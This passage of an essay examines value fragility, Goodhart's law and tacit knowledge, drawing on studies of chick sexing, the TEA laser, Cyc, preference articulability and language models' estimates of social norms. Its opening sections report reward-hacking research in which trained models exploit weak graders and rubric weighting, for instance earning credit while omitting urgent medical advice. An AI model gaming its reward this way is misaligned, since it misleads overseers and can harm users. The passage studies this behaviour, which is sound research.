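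For decades, economists have studied the related problem that an employer can usually pay people only for what she can observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) draws on this work and links fragility to complexity. Under its assumptions, a capable enough system causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains an astronomical number of bits, while a system of limited ability can do good with a rough objective. That fits the table, where the rough objective would have succeeded if optimisation had stopped early.

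The experiment closest to leaving out a value comes from Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria. Another model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was their share of the total weight.

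Part of the problem was bad marking. When a weak model did the marking, the reward rose sharply, but scores from a panel of three stronger models improved much less. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the credits that the medical model had newly learned to earn. The panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of them at the start of training and 65 per cent by the end. With a stronger marker, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. *MetaRubric* (2026) found a similar gap with different models, and also found that markers often gave credit when the required information was missing. These are failures to measure something the objective does mention, so they are little evidence about what happens to values it leaves out.

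But even with the stronger marker, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges who worked without them preferred the model as it was before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular things, which favours long answers that make many claims. Their evidence for this is only correlational.

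How the criteria are combined also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when each criterion earns a fixed share of the reward, a model can meet the easy ones and skip the one that matters. Advice to someone with chest pain might earn two-thirds of the marks by explaining the possible causes and the usual tests, without telling the person to call an ambulance. The proposed remedy is to group criteria and give credit only if an answer meets every criterion in a group. This would catch the omission if the rubric included calling an ambulance, but it can't help with a criterion that nobody wrote.

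These experiments support Goodhart's law, but the answers became only somewhat worse, as judged by AI models. The optimisation was also far weaker than anything Yudkowsky has in mind, so we can't conclude from these results whether a much stronger system would lose almost everything of value.

### Slightly different people

The general argument that it would is known as "extremal Goodhart". On Carlsmith's rough account, two sets of values may agree closely about ordinary cases, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger space of possibilities, where the agreement may break down. If it breaks down completely, the best possible outcome by one set of values can be expected to be only about as good as a random outcome by the other, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing. Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the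 agreement breaks down. The logarithms in the example provide one, and the plain sum shows that agreement need not break down.

He defines fragility as a relation between any two agents. If their values differ slightly even after both have reflected on them, a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will be poor by the other's. Whether people would agree after reflection is a separate question. Two people who disagree a great deal now might reach identical values by reflecting, and then fragility would not be a problem for either.

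Carlsmith also asks how extreme the optimisation has to be. A system that makes paperclips would be bad for people even if it tried only moderately hard, but its goal is very different from what people value. An AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty would behave much like an honest person in ordinary cases, and the difference might appear only under very strong optimisation. Powerful systems also might not optimise in this way. An AI might care partly about how it acts, or get most of what it wants from a small share of the available resources.

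Nothing in the argument is specific to AI, so it should also apply between humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future that endlessly repeated the best experience, or with pleasant illusions. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal future would have almost no value. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. Both would support a new hospital, but with unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarian would aim for nothingness. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through San Francisco and then end up on opposite sides of the region.

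The argument sets no limit on how small a difference in values can be and still matter, so it could apply among humans too, even though we share genes, bodies and ways of growing up and are much more like each other than like AIs. People might converge on the same values if they reflected, but Carlsmith regards this as a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has defended. If we took the argument as far as it goes, we would each have to distrust everyone else, and even our own future selves, whose values might shift a little after reading a book. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, raises a similar worry about our descendants, whose values will also differ from ours.

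Carlsmith does not draw this conclusion. He thinks that a great many humans, given that much power, would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. If he is right, then either small differences in values are often harmless or humans would not push their values to extremes, and the same might be true of an AI. But no human has ever had such power, and the record of those who came closest is not reassuring.

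### Would any capable agent get bored?

Boredom may be a bad example of a value that could go missing, because it is useful. An agent that always repeats the best method it knows will never find a better one, a problem researchers call the trade-off between exploitation and exploration. A machine built to mine gold would need to look for new deposits and try new drills, so it might acquire something like boredom without anyone building it in. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion thread about Yudkowsky's essay, one reader argues that a creature of roughly human ability would probably be stuck with a mediocre method if it did the same thing over and over.

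Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* accepts that any capable agent will explore, but points out that an agent that explores only to serve another goal will stop when exploring no longer serves it. Suppose a factory makes 100 paperclips an hour. It can stop for an hour of research, which has a 1 in 1000 chance of finding a method that makes one more paperclip an hour. With a million hours left, the research gains 1000 paperclips on average and loses 100, so the factory should do it. With fewer than 100,000 hours left, it loses more than it gains, and the factory should run the same process until the end. Research also tends to become less fruitful as the easy improvements run out. Someone who values variety for its own sake would still want something new on the last day.

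Evolution may have given us boredom because it made our ancestors explore, but, as with sweet food, we now want novelty whether or not it is useful. Our sense of novelty is also quite particular. Nobody gets bored with breathing, though it is repetitive. Playing the same level of a video game for ever would be boring even if the colours changed slightly each time. An agent that explored only to make more paperclips would vary whatever affected the number of paperclips, and would have no reason to vary the things we find interesting.

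This reply seems right about a single system with a fixed goal and no rivals. It is less clearly right if many systems compete, as another reader in the thread suggests, because each would have to keep adapting to the others and exploration might always remain useful. A universe of rival paperclip factories would then contain much ingenious engineering, but probably nothing that we value, since the factories could do that engineering without anyone there to enjoy it.

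Some readers of *In Praise of Boredom* questioned whether Yudkowsky was describing human boredom or only his own. Plenty of people are happy to go bowling for years, or to play the same racing game thousands of times. If he was describing only his own, people differ about one of the values whose loss he thinks would be ruinous, which makes Carlsmith's question about humans harder to dismiss.

### Blunders and competent mistakes

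Dreyfus also described machines that go wrong because their makers left something out, but those machines fail at the task they were given. The household robot that gives the present to the baker's daughter was programmed to give it to the birthday child. The system that cuts c to 0.01, by contrast, achieves almost the highest score its objective allows.

A robot that was better at telling situations apart would therefore give fewer presents to the wrong children, but a better optimiser would do more harm, because it would take the last hundredth of a unit from c. If Dreyfus had been right that machines without bodies and needs like ours would never cope with everyday situations, Yudkowsky would have had much less to worry about, because such machines would be unlikely to take control of the future.

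Blunders are also easier to notice. Anyone in the bakery could see the robot had made a mistake. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with the weak marker, the panel's ratings peaked around the middle of training, but the training reward was highest at the end, so someone watching only the reward would have seen no reason to stop.

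## What happens when people try to put know-how into words

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, in which people keep amending an objective as they notice what it lacks, works only for things that people can name. Dreyfus thought that much of what guides skilled people cannot be stated in a form that an outsider could use. One can test this claim by finding a skill that skilled people cannot explain, writing down as much of it as possible, and giving the result to someone who lacks the skill. If that person can then do the job, the claim is false for that skill. A failure is less conclusive, because the writers may have given up too soon or left something out on purpose.

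### Copying a laser

Gas lasers produce more power at higher pressure, but in dense gas an electric current tends to jump across in a single arc instead of spreading evenly, as the laser requires. A Canadian defence laboratory avoided this in 1968 by using pulses of current too short for an arc to form. It announced the design, the TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure"), in early 1970. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built a simple version could build another in a few days.

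In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist of science Harry Collins followed the design as it spread to Britain. He found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members in the summer of 1971. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and some had access to unpublished reports. The people who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had moved from one laboratory to another. Two groups tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

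Secrecy caused some of the trouble. Laboratories competed with each other, and one scientist told Collins that he always gave visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But the builders also did not know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which it could not manage. Yet electrodes that another British laboratory had filed roughly to shape worked, and so did the lengths of aluminium banister rail that an American one had used.

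In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a detail that a laser's circuit diagram leaves out. Someone working from the diagram naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode is then too long for the laser to work, because a long wire resists rapid changes in current. Someone who has visited a working laboratory builds a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

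Collins used the laser to illustrate his view that all knowledge depends partly on tacit rules that may be impossible to formulate even in principle, but the example supports a weaker claim. The point about the wire takes one sentence to state, and the early articles omitted it because nobody had noticed that readers needed it. Collins conceded that a laboratory might one day build a working laser from published sources alone, and that a new experimental field suited his argument unusually well. By the time he wrote, one article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to follow it, but had begun by telephoning the people who wrote it to check the measurements.

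### Sexing chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks soon after hatching, about a month before the birds' combs make their sex obvious. Professional chick sexers open each chick's vent and look at a pinhead-sized bump for about half a second. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98 per cent right. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), sexers claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide, and simply see that a chick is male or female.

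Irving Biederman, a psychologist who studied perception, had looked on and off for almost twenty years at a published set of 18 pictures of chicks' genitals without finding what distinguished the sexes. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how he and Margaret Shiffrar asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part of the pictures that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump there is convex in males and flat or concave in females. They drew the shapes for Carlson, who agreed.

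They then showed the 18 pictures to 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. About half of them went on to read a page of instructions, which took roughly a minute. It told them to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look at the swelling between or just above their ends. A male's would be round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's would be flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. The others, who tried again without reading the page, went from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professionals averaged 72 per cent on the same pictures. After reading the page, the novices also tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals, which suggests that they were now using something like the professionals' criterion.

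The page did not turn novices into professionals. The pictures mostly showed rare and difficult types. At work, professionals saw an ordinary mix of chicks, could squeeze a live chick to make a doubtful bump clearer, and were right about 99 per cent of the time. Biederman and Shiffrar estimated that the instructed novices would have scored about 90 per cent on an ordinary mix. One hatchery in the 1960s paid its sexers 1 cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they lost money if they were right less than 97.2 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, a novice would have lost almost 3 cents a bird. The page also doesn't teach anyone to hold a chick and open its vent without hurting it.

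Still, it conveyed in a minute much of what the professionals had learned over months of practice on live birds, with an expert checking their answers. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram of the shapes during training. Some already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but a beginner who hears this doesn't know which part of the picture should be round. So the fact that an expert can't explain a skill is weak evidence that nobody could.

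### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge people could state but do not, because they are keeping it secret, do not realise someone else needs it, or have not noticed they have it. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the body. The usual example is riding a bicycle, since no rider can apply the formula for staying upright fast enough. Collins pointed out that on an asteroid with very weak gravity, a bicycle would topple so slowly that the rider could follow instructions. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people can acquire it and keep it up to date only by taking part. According to Taber, who reviewed the book, Collins thought of individuals as parasites on this shared knowledge. Cycling in traffic requires some of it, because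 customs about who gives way and what it means to catch a driver's eye differ between cities and change over time.

The knowledge about the wire in the laser looks relational, since Collins could explain it in an interview. Anyone could still add the missing sentence, even if one calls the knowledge collective because physicists learn from each other what a circuit diagram can leave out. In chick sexing, what the novices learned from the page was also relational, although the skill had seemed to depend on a trained eye, which would make it somatic. The somatic part is what they still had to learn after reading the page, such as how to handle the bird and perhaps how to work quickly.

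Dreyfus's strongest cases, such as knowing how to behave at a birthday party, mostly involve collective know-how. The laser and chick-sexing cases don't show whether anyone could write that know-how down.

### Cyc

The largest attempt to put know-how into words began in 1984, when the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc. He thought that programs kept failing because they lacked the ordinary knowledge that articles and textbooks take for granted. His staff would enter this knowledge by hand, as statements in formal logic, until the program knew enough to learn the rest by reading. He expected this to take about ten years.

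Many of these statements are true only in some settings. People cannot turn into bats, for example, but in Dracula one does. Lenat's team therefore divided Cyc's knowledge into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions. The program then had to work out which microtheory applied to a given case, a task that resembles Minsky's problem of choosing the right frame. A well-known story about Cyc concerns a man called Fred, who was shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had the information that people have no electrical parts, but it treated Fred and his razor as a single thing that did have them, so it asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving.

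By the usual estimates, Cyc contained about 30 million statements when Lenat died in 2023, and had taken about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. It found some practical uses, including helping a hospital identify patients for medical research. But it never became able to learn the rest of common sense by reading. Language models now handle everyday questions far better, though nobody typed such statements into them.

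This is good evidence against the practical project of writing common sense as explicit rules. It is less clear what it shows about the limits of language, because Cyc's staff wrote in formal logic, which is much more restrictive than English, and may have started with the wrong statements. There was also no complete version of common sense to compare their work with, so no one could tell what share of it they had captured.

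### Three ways to predict a choice

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, found a way to make such a comparison for matters of taste and professional judgement. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had made about them in the ordinary course of life, and set 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: mathematics, programming, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Some judgements are gatekeepers' decisions, such as whether a conference accepted a paper. Others are experts' selections, such as magazine picks, or the combined votes of a crowd, such as upvotes for a joke.

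Spangher and colleagues then compared three kinds of model. The first used only programs, which can check whether code passes its tests or measure a story's length. The second added criteria in words, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" for a mathematical answer. A language model scored each text on each criterion, and another model learned to combine the scores. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and people's choices, without being told what to look for. They call the difference between the second model and the third the articulability gap.

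They scored each model by its AUC, which measures how well it separates what people chose from what they did not. Suppose we pick one story that readers upvoted heavily and one that they did not. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks the first above the second, so guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect model earns 1. The articulated share is the fraction of the trained model's advantage over guessing that the programs and worded criteria also achieve. For upvotes on a Reddit forum where people post short stories, the worded criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model 0.792, so the share is

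(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57 per cent

These scores, and the shares that Spangher and colleagues report for other tasks, do not include the main correction for spurious cues, which are features that predict people's choices but have nothing to do with quality.

### Could better criteria close the gap?

Spangher and colleagues tested whether better criteria would have raised the score. For the stories, they increased the number of criteria from 8 to 144, and the score rose from 0.607 to 0.665, then levelled off. To estimate what they had missed, they borrowed a method from ecology. If most of the birds a naturalist nets today belong to species already on the list, there are probably few species left to find. In the last rounds of searching, about half of the proposed criteria were still new, but these added almost nothing to the score. They calculated that, to close the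 gap for stories, a single undiscovered criterion would have to be at least 22 times as valuable as the best whole round of searching.

The same calculation gives much weaker evidence of tacit knowledge for other tasks. For jokes, one more criterion that helped as much as the best round did might be enough to close the gap. For four tasks, including predicting which press releases journalists would use, criteria not yet found might close the gap, so Spangher and colleagues do not treat it as evidence of anything tacit.

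They also rewrote the criteria to make them clearer, tried other language models as readers, and tried other ways of combining the scores. None of these changes closed the gap for the tasks they tested. They could only partly reconstruct the trained model's ranking of the stories from the criteria, and the part they could not reconstruct accounted for 85 per cent of the gap.

But Spangher and colleagues drew on 53,413 criteria from published rubrics, professional guides and community rules, and had language models propose others, rather than having experts write criteria for the study. Nobody asked an editor to circle the part that mattered, as Biederman and Shiffrar asked Carlson to do. Biederman's own search had stalled long before he met Carlson.

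### Results by field

The table gives scores for seven of the tasks, with shares calculated as they were for the stories. The last column shows the trained model's score after Spangher and colleagues corrected for spurious cues, which they did for a version that read only the texts.

| Prediction | Programs and worded criteria | Trained model | Articulated share | Trained model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
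| Which press releases journalists use | 0.749 | 0.774 | 91% | 0.729 |
| Which public comments on US regulations get a response | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% | 0.733 |
| Which jokes get upvotes | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% | 0.641 |
| Which answers get votes on a mathematics site | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% | 0.578 |
| Which papers a machine-learning conference accepts | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% | 0.654 |
| Which papers are cited most | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% | 0.773 |
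| Which short stories get upvotes | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% | 0.737 |

Before the correction, people's choices in law, journalism, programming and mathematics were mostly predictable from stated criteria, but choices in peer review and fiction were much less predictable. Spangher and colleagues were surprised that humour was not among the hardest fields to put into words. Programs alone did badly at predicting which jokes people liked, but criteria stated in words, such as "misdirection/reveal", did well.

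The correction changes the results considerably. Spangher and colleagues listed cues for each task, such as the number of very short paragraphs in a story or the amount of fashionable vocabulary in a paper, and removed the part of the trained model's score that they could predict from those cues. To test their method of finding cues, they added a footnote mark to 55 per cent of the popular jokes and 15 per cent of the others. The method detected the mark, even when they disguised it as a point of craft called "typographic closure after the punchline".

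After the correction, the trained model still beat the worded criteria in only three of 13 tasks, including the stories and the citations. If we leave the criteria's score for the stories at 0.665, the articulated share rises from 57 to 70 per cent. Spangher and colleagues regard the other ten results as uninformative because the correction also removes real quality. For instance, a longer story may also be better, so removing the effect of length removes some of its merit.

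They prefer a different test, which measures how much the trained model adds once a predictor has both the criteria and the cues. The model adds 0.099 for stories, but only 0.013 and 0.006 for rewards that users offered for good answers on a mathematics site and a programming site. The gap therefore seems well established for stories, and probably for citations, but small or uncertain in many other fields.

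### Who is reading the criteria

How much a criterion conveys depends on its reader. Spangher and colleagues gave the same 45 criteria for stories to five language models. Programs alone scored 0.612. Adding the criteria raised the score to 0.660 when the strongest model read them, but only to 0.619 when the weakest did. One of the best criteria for jokes was "virality/shareability", which barely explains what makes a joke funny but works for a reader that already has a good idea of what people like to share.

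These criteria are not quite explicit rules, because a language model already has much of the skill, like a person told to "be kind". The articulated share therefore probably overstates how much the words convey by themselves. It may also understate how much they would convey to an experienced human editor, who might get more out of "no stumbles read aloud" than any of the five models did.

The trained model is also a limited measure, because it is only the best predictor that Spangher and colleagues built. The 57 per cent is a share of what that model could predict, and people may respond to much that it missed. For the conference papers, the models read only the abstract and details such as the title. The average recommendation of half the reviewers, who had the whole paper, predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the trained model.

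### More judges, wider gaps

The gaps tended to be wider when more people took part in a judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. They were narrowest where experts picked a few winners and widest where a crowd voted. For academic papers, the articulated share was 64 per cent for special recognition at conferences, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations. For stories, there was no gap for a list of the year's best.

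We would expect this if the gap consisted partly of collective tacit knowledge. Spangher and colleagues use the example of writing a genuine love letter, which they borrow from Collins and Martin Kusch. Any fixed recipe would soon stop working, because people would learn to recognise letters that followed it. Two assistants who read texts with large gaps often noticed a similar quality in them. Some were novel or ended with a twist, and one can't tell whether an idea is novel without knowing what everyone else has been writing.

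But other explanations also fit. Expert judges may have to defend their selections, which would give them a reason to choose on grounds they can state. Their choices were also the hardest for any model to predict, and citations measure attention as well as merit. Spangher and colleagues say that they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge as a person holds it, and that they did not separate somatic from collective knowledge. They tried to rule out other explanations one by one, so there could still be one that nobody has thought of.

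None of the 42 tasks involves judging whether an action is right or wrong, so applying the results to moral values takes some guesswork. We might expect a wide gap because many people share a community's sense of what is decent, but a narrower one because people are expected to give reasons for their moral judgements, as an editor may have to for her selections. Studies that test whether language models can predict people's judgements about everyday norms provide more direct evidence.

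### Choosing by the stated criteria

Even a modest gap can matter when someone uses the criteria to choose. Spangher and colleagues compared the two models' top choices in cases where people had picked from a group, such as the answers to one question. The trained model matched people's choices more often in 13 of 16 tasks. When the models disagreed about which paper in a group was highly cited, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the model using the worded criteria. When they disagreed about which answer had been accepted on the mathematics site, it was right 1.4 times as often.

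They then ran a test related to Goodhart's law. For each prompt, they had three language models write 18 responses in various styles, and for the fiction prompts they added real stories by people. Each predictor ranked the whole pool. The trained model's top choice averaged about the 70th percentile in the ranking by worded criteria, while the top choice under the worded criteria averaged only about the 60th percentile in the trained model's ranking. Choosing by the worded criteria therefore lost more of what the trained model had learned than choosing by the trained model lost of the criteria.

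The difference is not large and may come partly from the design, because the trained model received the scores on the criteria as well as the texts. No human readers judged the generated stories, so both rankings could be wrong about them. Spangher and colleagues also did not train a system to score highly on either ranking, which would have shown whether the loss grows as optimisation gets stronger.

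One prompt asked for a story about a necromancer who uses his powers in an unusual way. The story ranked first by the written criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, which got full marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The trained model ranked first a quiet first-person account with no dialogue, which got full marks for voice and none for escalation or payoff. Each story came about tenth of 22 in the other ranking. The same split appeared across more than 7,000 generated stories, with the criteria favoring escalation, payoff and dialogue, and the trained model giving more weight to rhythm, ambiguity and voice. A writing system trained to satisfy the criteria would presumably produce many stories like the master-and-apprentice scene.

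## What language models have learned of unwritten norms

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. Its makers then adjust it, mostly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Some also train it on pictures or give it a written list of principles. But nobody gives it a manual of manners, and it has never shared a lift with strangers or had to apologise for a tactless remark. It has picked up most of what it knows about how to behave in different situations from things people wrote for other reasons.

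Language models provide a test of both arguments. Dreyfus doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had needs and a body like ours, so a model that judged unwritten norms as well as people do would be evidence against his view. Yudkowsky's thesis is about a machine that cannot study people, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of what they wrote. Its successes and failures therefore give some idea of how much of the long description of human values is contained in their writing.

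### Rating 555 situations

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used a survey that paired 37 behaviours, such as crying, whistling and playing cards, with 15 settings, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. There were also 555 American participants, and each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

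Strimling and colleagues then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, estimate the average American rating of each scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and the ratings of all 555 participants were further off. When they rounded the model's estimates to whole numbers, as participants had answered, two participants came closer to the average than the model. Three models from later in 2025 came closer than 96 to 98.7 per cent of participants, also in whole numbers.

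The comparison favours the models, because people gave their own opinion while the model had to predict the average. Suppose half the participants rate singing on a bus at 2 and the other half at 6. The average is 4, so everyone is 2 points away from it, even those who know what other people think. A model that answers 4 beats them all, though nobody holds that opinion. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but reply that someone who rates how appropriate a behaviour is estimates a shared standard rather than stating a personal taste. That is plausible for fighting in church, but less so for chewing gum on a date.

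*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), a later paper by the same team, had 320 people do the model's task of estimating average ratings. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often chose extreme answers when asked to estimate an average, as if a behaviour had to be simply right or wrong. But their mistakes differed from person to person, so averaging their estimates made them much more accurate. Averaging several models helped little, because models tend to make the same mistakes. The best estimates came from combining people's estimates with the models', which suggests that the models had missed something that ordinary people know.

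### Where the models went wrong

The table shows five of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 was furthest from the average, with the estimates of the three later models.

| Scenario | Americans' average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
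| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.39 | 7.85 | 8.28 | 6.85 | 7.35 |

The error about waving nearly disappeared in the later models, but all four judged mumbling too harshly and kissing too leniently. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took reading in church to mean reading hymns and scripture, while most of the models took it to mean reading a novel. Mumbling sounds rude, but it is the most considerate way to talk during a film. Kissing in cinemas may be more common in stories than in life, and stories rarely mention the person sitting behind the couple.

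They call these explanations speculative, and suggest that full social understanding may need lived experience as well as text. But the scenarios are only a few words long, and some errors may come from reading those words differently. Even a weekly churchgoer could picture a novel. Still, the mistake about mumbling is the kind Dreyfus would have predicted, because the model seems to judge the behaviour by its usual reputation and overlook the effect of the setting.

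### Ninety societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), by three members of the same team, extends the work beyond the United States. It uses a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. Four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimated the average rating in each society.

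Within a given society, the models' estimates followed people's ratings closely, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. But a model could do quite well on this measure by giving the same answers for every society, since some behavior, such as arguing in a library, annoys people in most places. To test whether the models had learned anything about particular societies, Eriksson and colleagues took one scenario at a time and compared the 90 estimates with the 90 survey results.

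The models underestimated how much societies differ. On average, the spread of their estimates was between 43 and 49 per cent of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. The average correlation between their estimates and the survey results was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 means a perfect match in the pattern and 0 means no relation. Correcting for noise in the data raised this only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

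Eriksson and colleagues also compared the models with individual respondents. On average over the 90 societies, GPT-5.4 came closer to a society's average than 46 per cent of its people did, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than 82 per cent. In the society where GPT-5.4 did worst, it came closer than only 2 per cent. The models therefore seem to judge manners better than nearly everyone only in places like the United States.

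When the question did not name a society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth model's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. These answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, so the models seem to have defaulted to their own estimates of American answers. Translating the questions into local languages helped a little, but none of the models reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

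None of the survey's samples was nationally representative, and about 70 per cent of respondents in a typical society were students. But the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 nations with survey data from about 90,000 people. It reports that the models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped others, especially in the Middle East. Eriksson and colleagues also found smaller errors for more developed societies, but most of this pattern disappeared once they allowed for how typical each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios.

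### What people leave out of writing

The models' knowledge of cultural differences depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models ranked the behaviours in nearly the same order.

The survey also asked what somebody who disapproved of a behaviour would object to. The more often people answered that it was vulgar, rather than inconsiderate or senseless, the better the models identified which societies minded it. This held after Eriksson and colleagues controlled for how much societies differed over each scenario. They suggest that people discuss vulgarity more explicitly, so models' training text contains more about it. Travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, for example, but a guide is less likely to explain how acceptable it is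 to talk in a queue in each of 90 countries, because locals rarely notice that they have a view on it.

If this is right, it matters to Dreyfus's argument. He held that people take their background practices for granted until something breaks down, and they write about the breakdowns. Text would then contain a great deal about what shocks a community and little about what its members do without comment, so a machine trained on it would learn more about violations of norms than about ordinary behavior.

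One supplementary test fits this picture. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models how norms had changed over twenty years, and compared the answers with a survey from the early 2000s. GPT-5's estimates had a modest correlation of 0.24 with the measured changes, but this fell to −0.08 when the researchers removed the scenarios about listening to music on headphones. Without those scenarios, two other models also had no success, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates still correlated with the measured changes, at 0.35. People have written a lot about headphones, which may explain the difference, but headphone norms may also have changed more than the others, which would make their change the easiest to estimate.

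Eriksson and colleagues call the explanation from text coverage provisional because it rests on 15 behaviours. They also cannot tell whether the models lack the knowledge or fail to use it when answering in numbers. Text can also convey a norm that nobody states. A novelist who writes that two characters lowered their voices as they entered a chapel states no rule, but a reader of many such sentences could work out how loudly people speak in chapels. Something like this must explain why GPT-4.5 did so well on American norms, since few people have written about whether one may do a jigsaw puzzle on a bus. Some similar ratings were in print, because the American survey extended a method from 1974, but knowing the method would not give a model the answers for a new list of behaviours.

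Both surveys were also limited to behaviour that researchers had names for. Neither asked how long to hold someone's gaze, or how late a laugh can come before it hurts someone's feelings.

### "This" and "that"

Some conventions depend on where a person's body is. In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) study one that children learn by about age three, the difference between "this" and "that". In one scene, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit, one near each of them and one in the middle. The reader, as Ava, tells Irie, "Eat that plate of fruit." Irie does, and the reader has to say which fruit is left. Since "that" usually means something farther away, the natural answer is the plate near Ava and the one in the middle.

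Wang and colleagues put questions like this to 160 English speakers and 160 Chinese speakers, some with "this" or "that" alone and others with words like "mine" and "yours" added. When the reader was speaking and "that" was the only clue, 81.5 per cent of the English speakers but only 52 per cent of the Chinese speakers took it to mean the far plate. When the other person said "this", 86 per cent of the Chinese speakers and 62.5 per cent of the English speakers understood it from that person's position. Most of the remaining English speakers took it to mean the plate near themselves.

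Five models from 2025 did much worse. They often answered that all three plates of fruit were still there, although somebody had just eaten one. In English, they gave this answer 12 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the wording, while people gave it 1 per cent of the time or less. The models also showed no clear sign of the difference between English and Chinese speakers. Adding "mine" or "yours" helped the models, as it helped people.

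Wang and colleagues argue that even if the models chose "all of the above" to play safe, they had not understood the scene, since anyone who had would see that the option was impossible. That is a fair reply, but the instructions may also have encouraged the choice, because the models had to answer in a form that listed the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. With only five scenes, the result is evidence that these models did not picture the table, but weaker evidence that no model trained on text could learn to do so. People also had only the text to go on, but they could draw on years of reaching for things and pointing at them.

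### Long-term memory and new company

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, offer a theory of human norms that models the mind on language models. On their account, people mostly act by completing a pattern, as if answering what a person like them does in a situation like this. They distinguish explicit norms, such as laws, which people can state precisely, from implicit norms, which "resist verbal formulation", such as the distance people keep in conversation.

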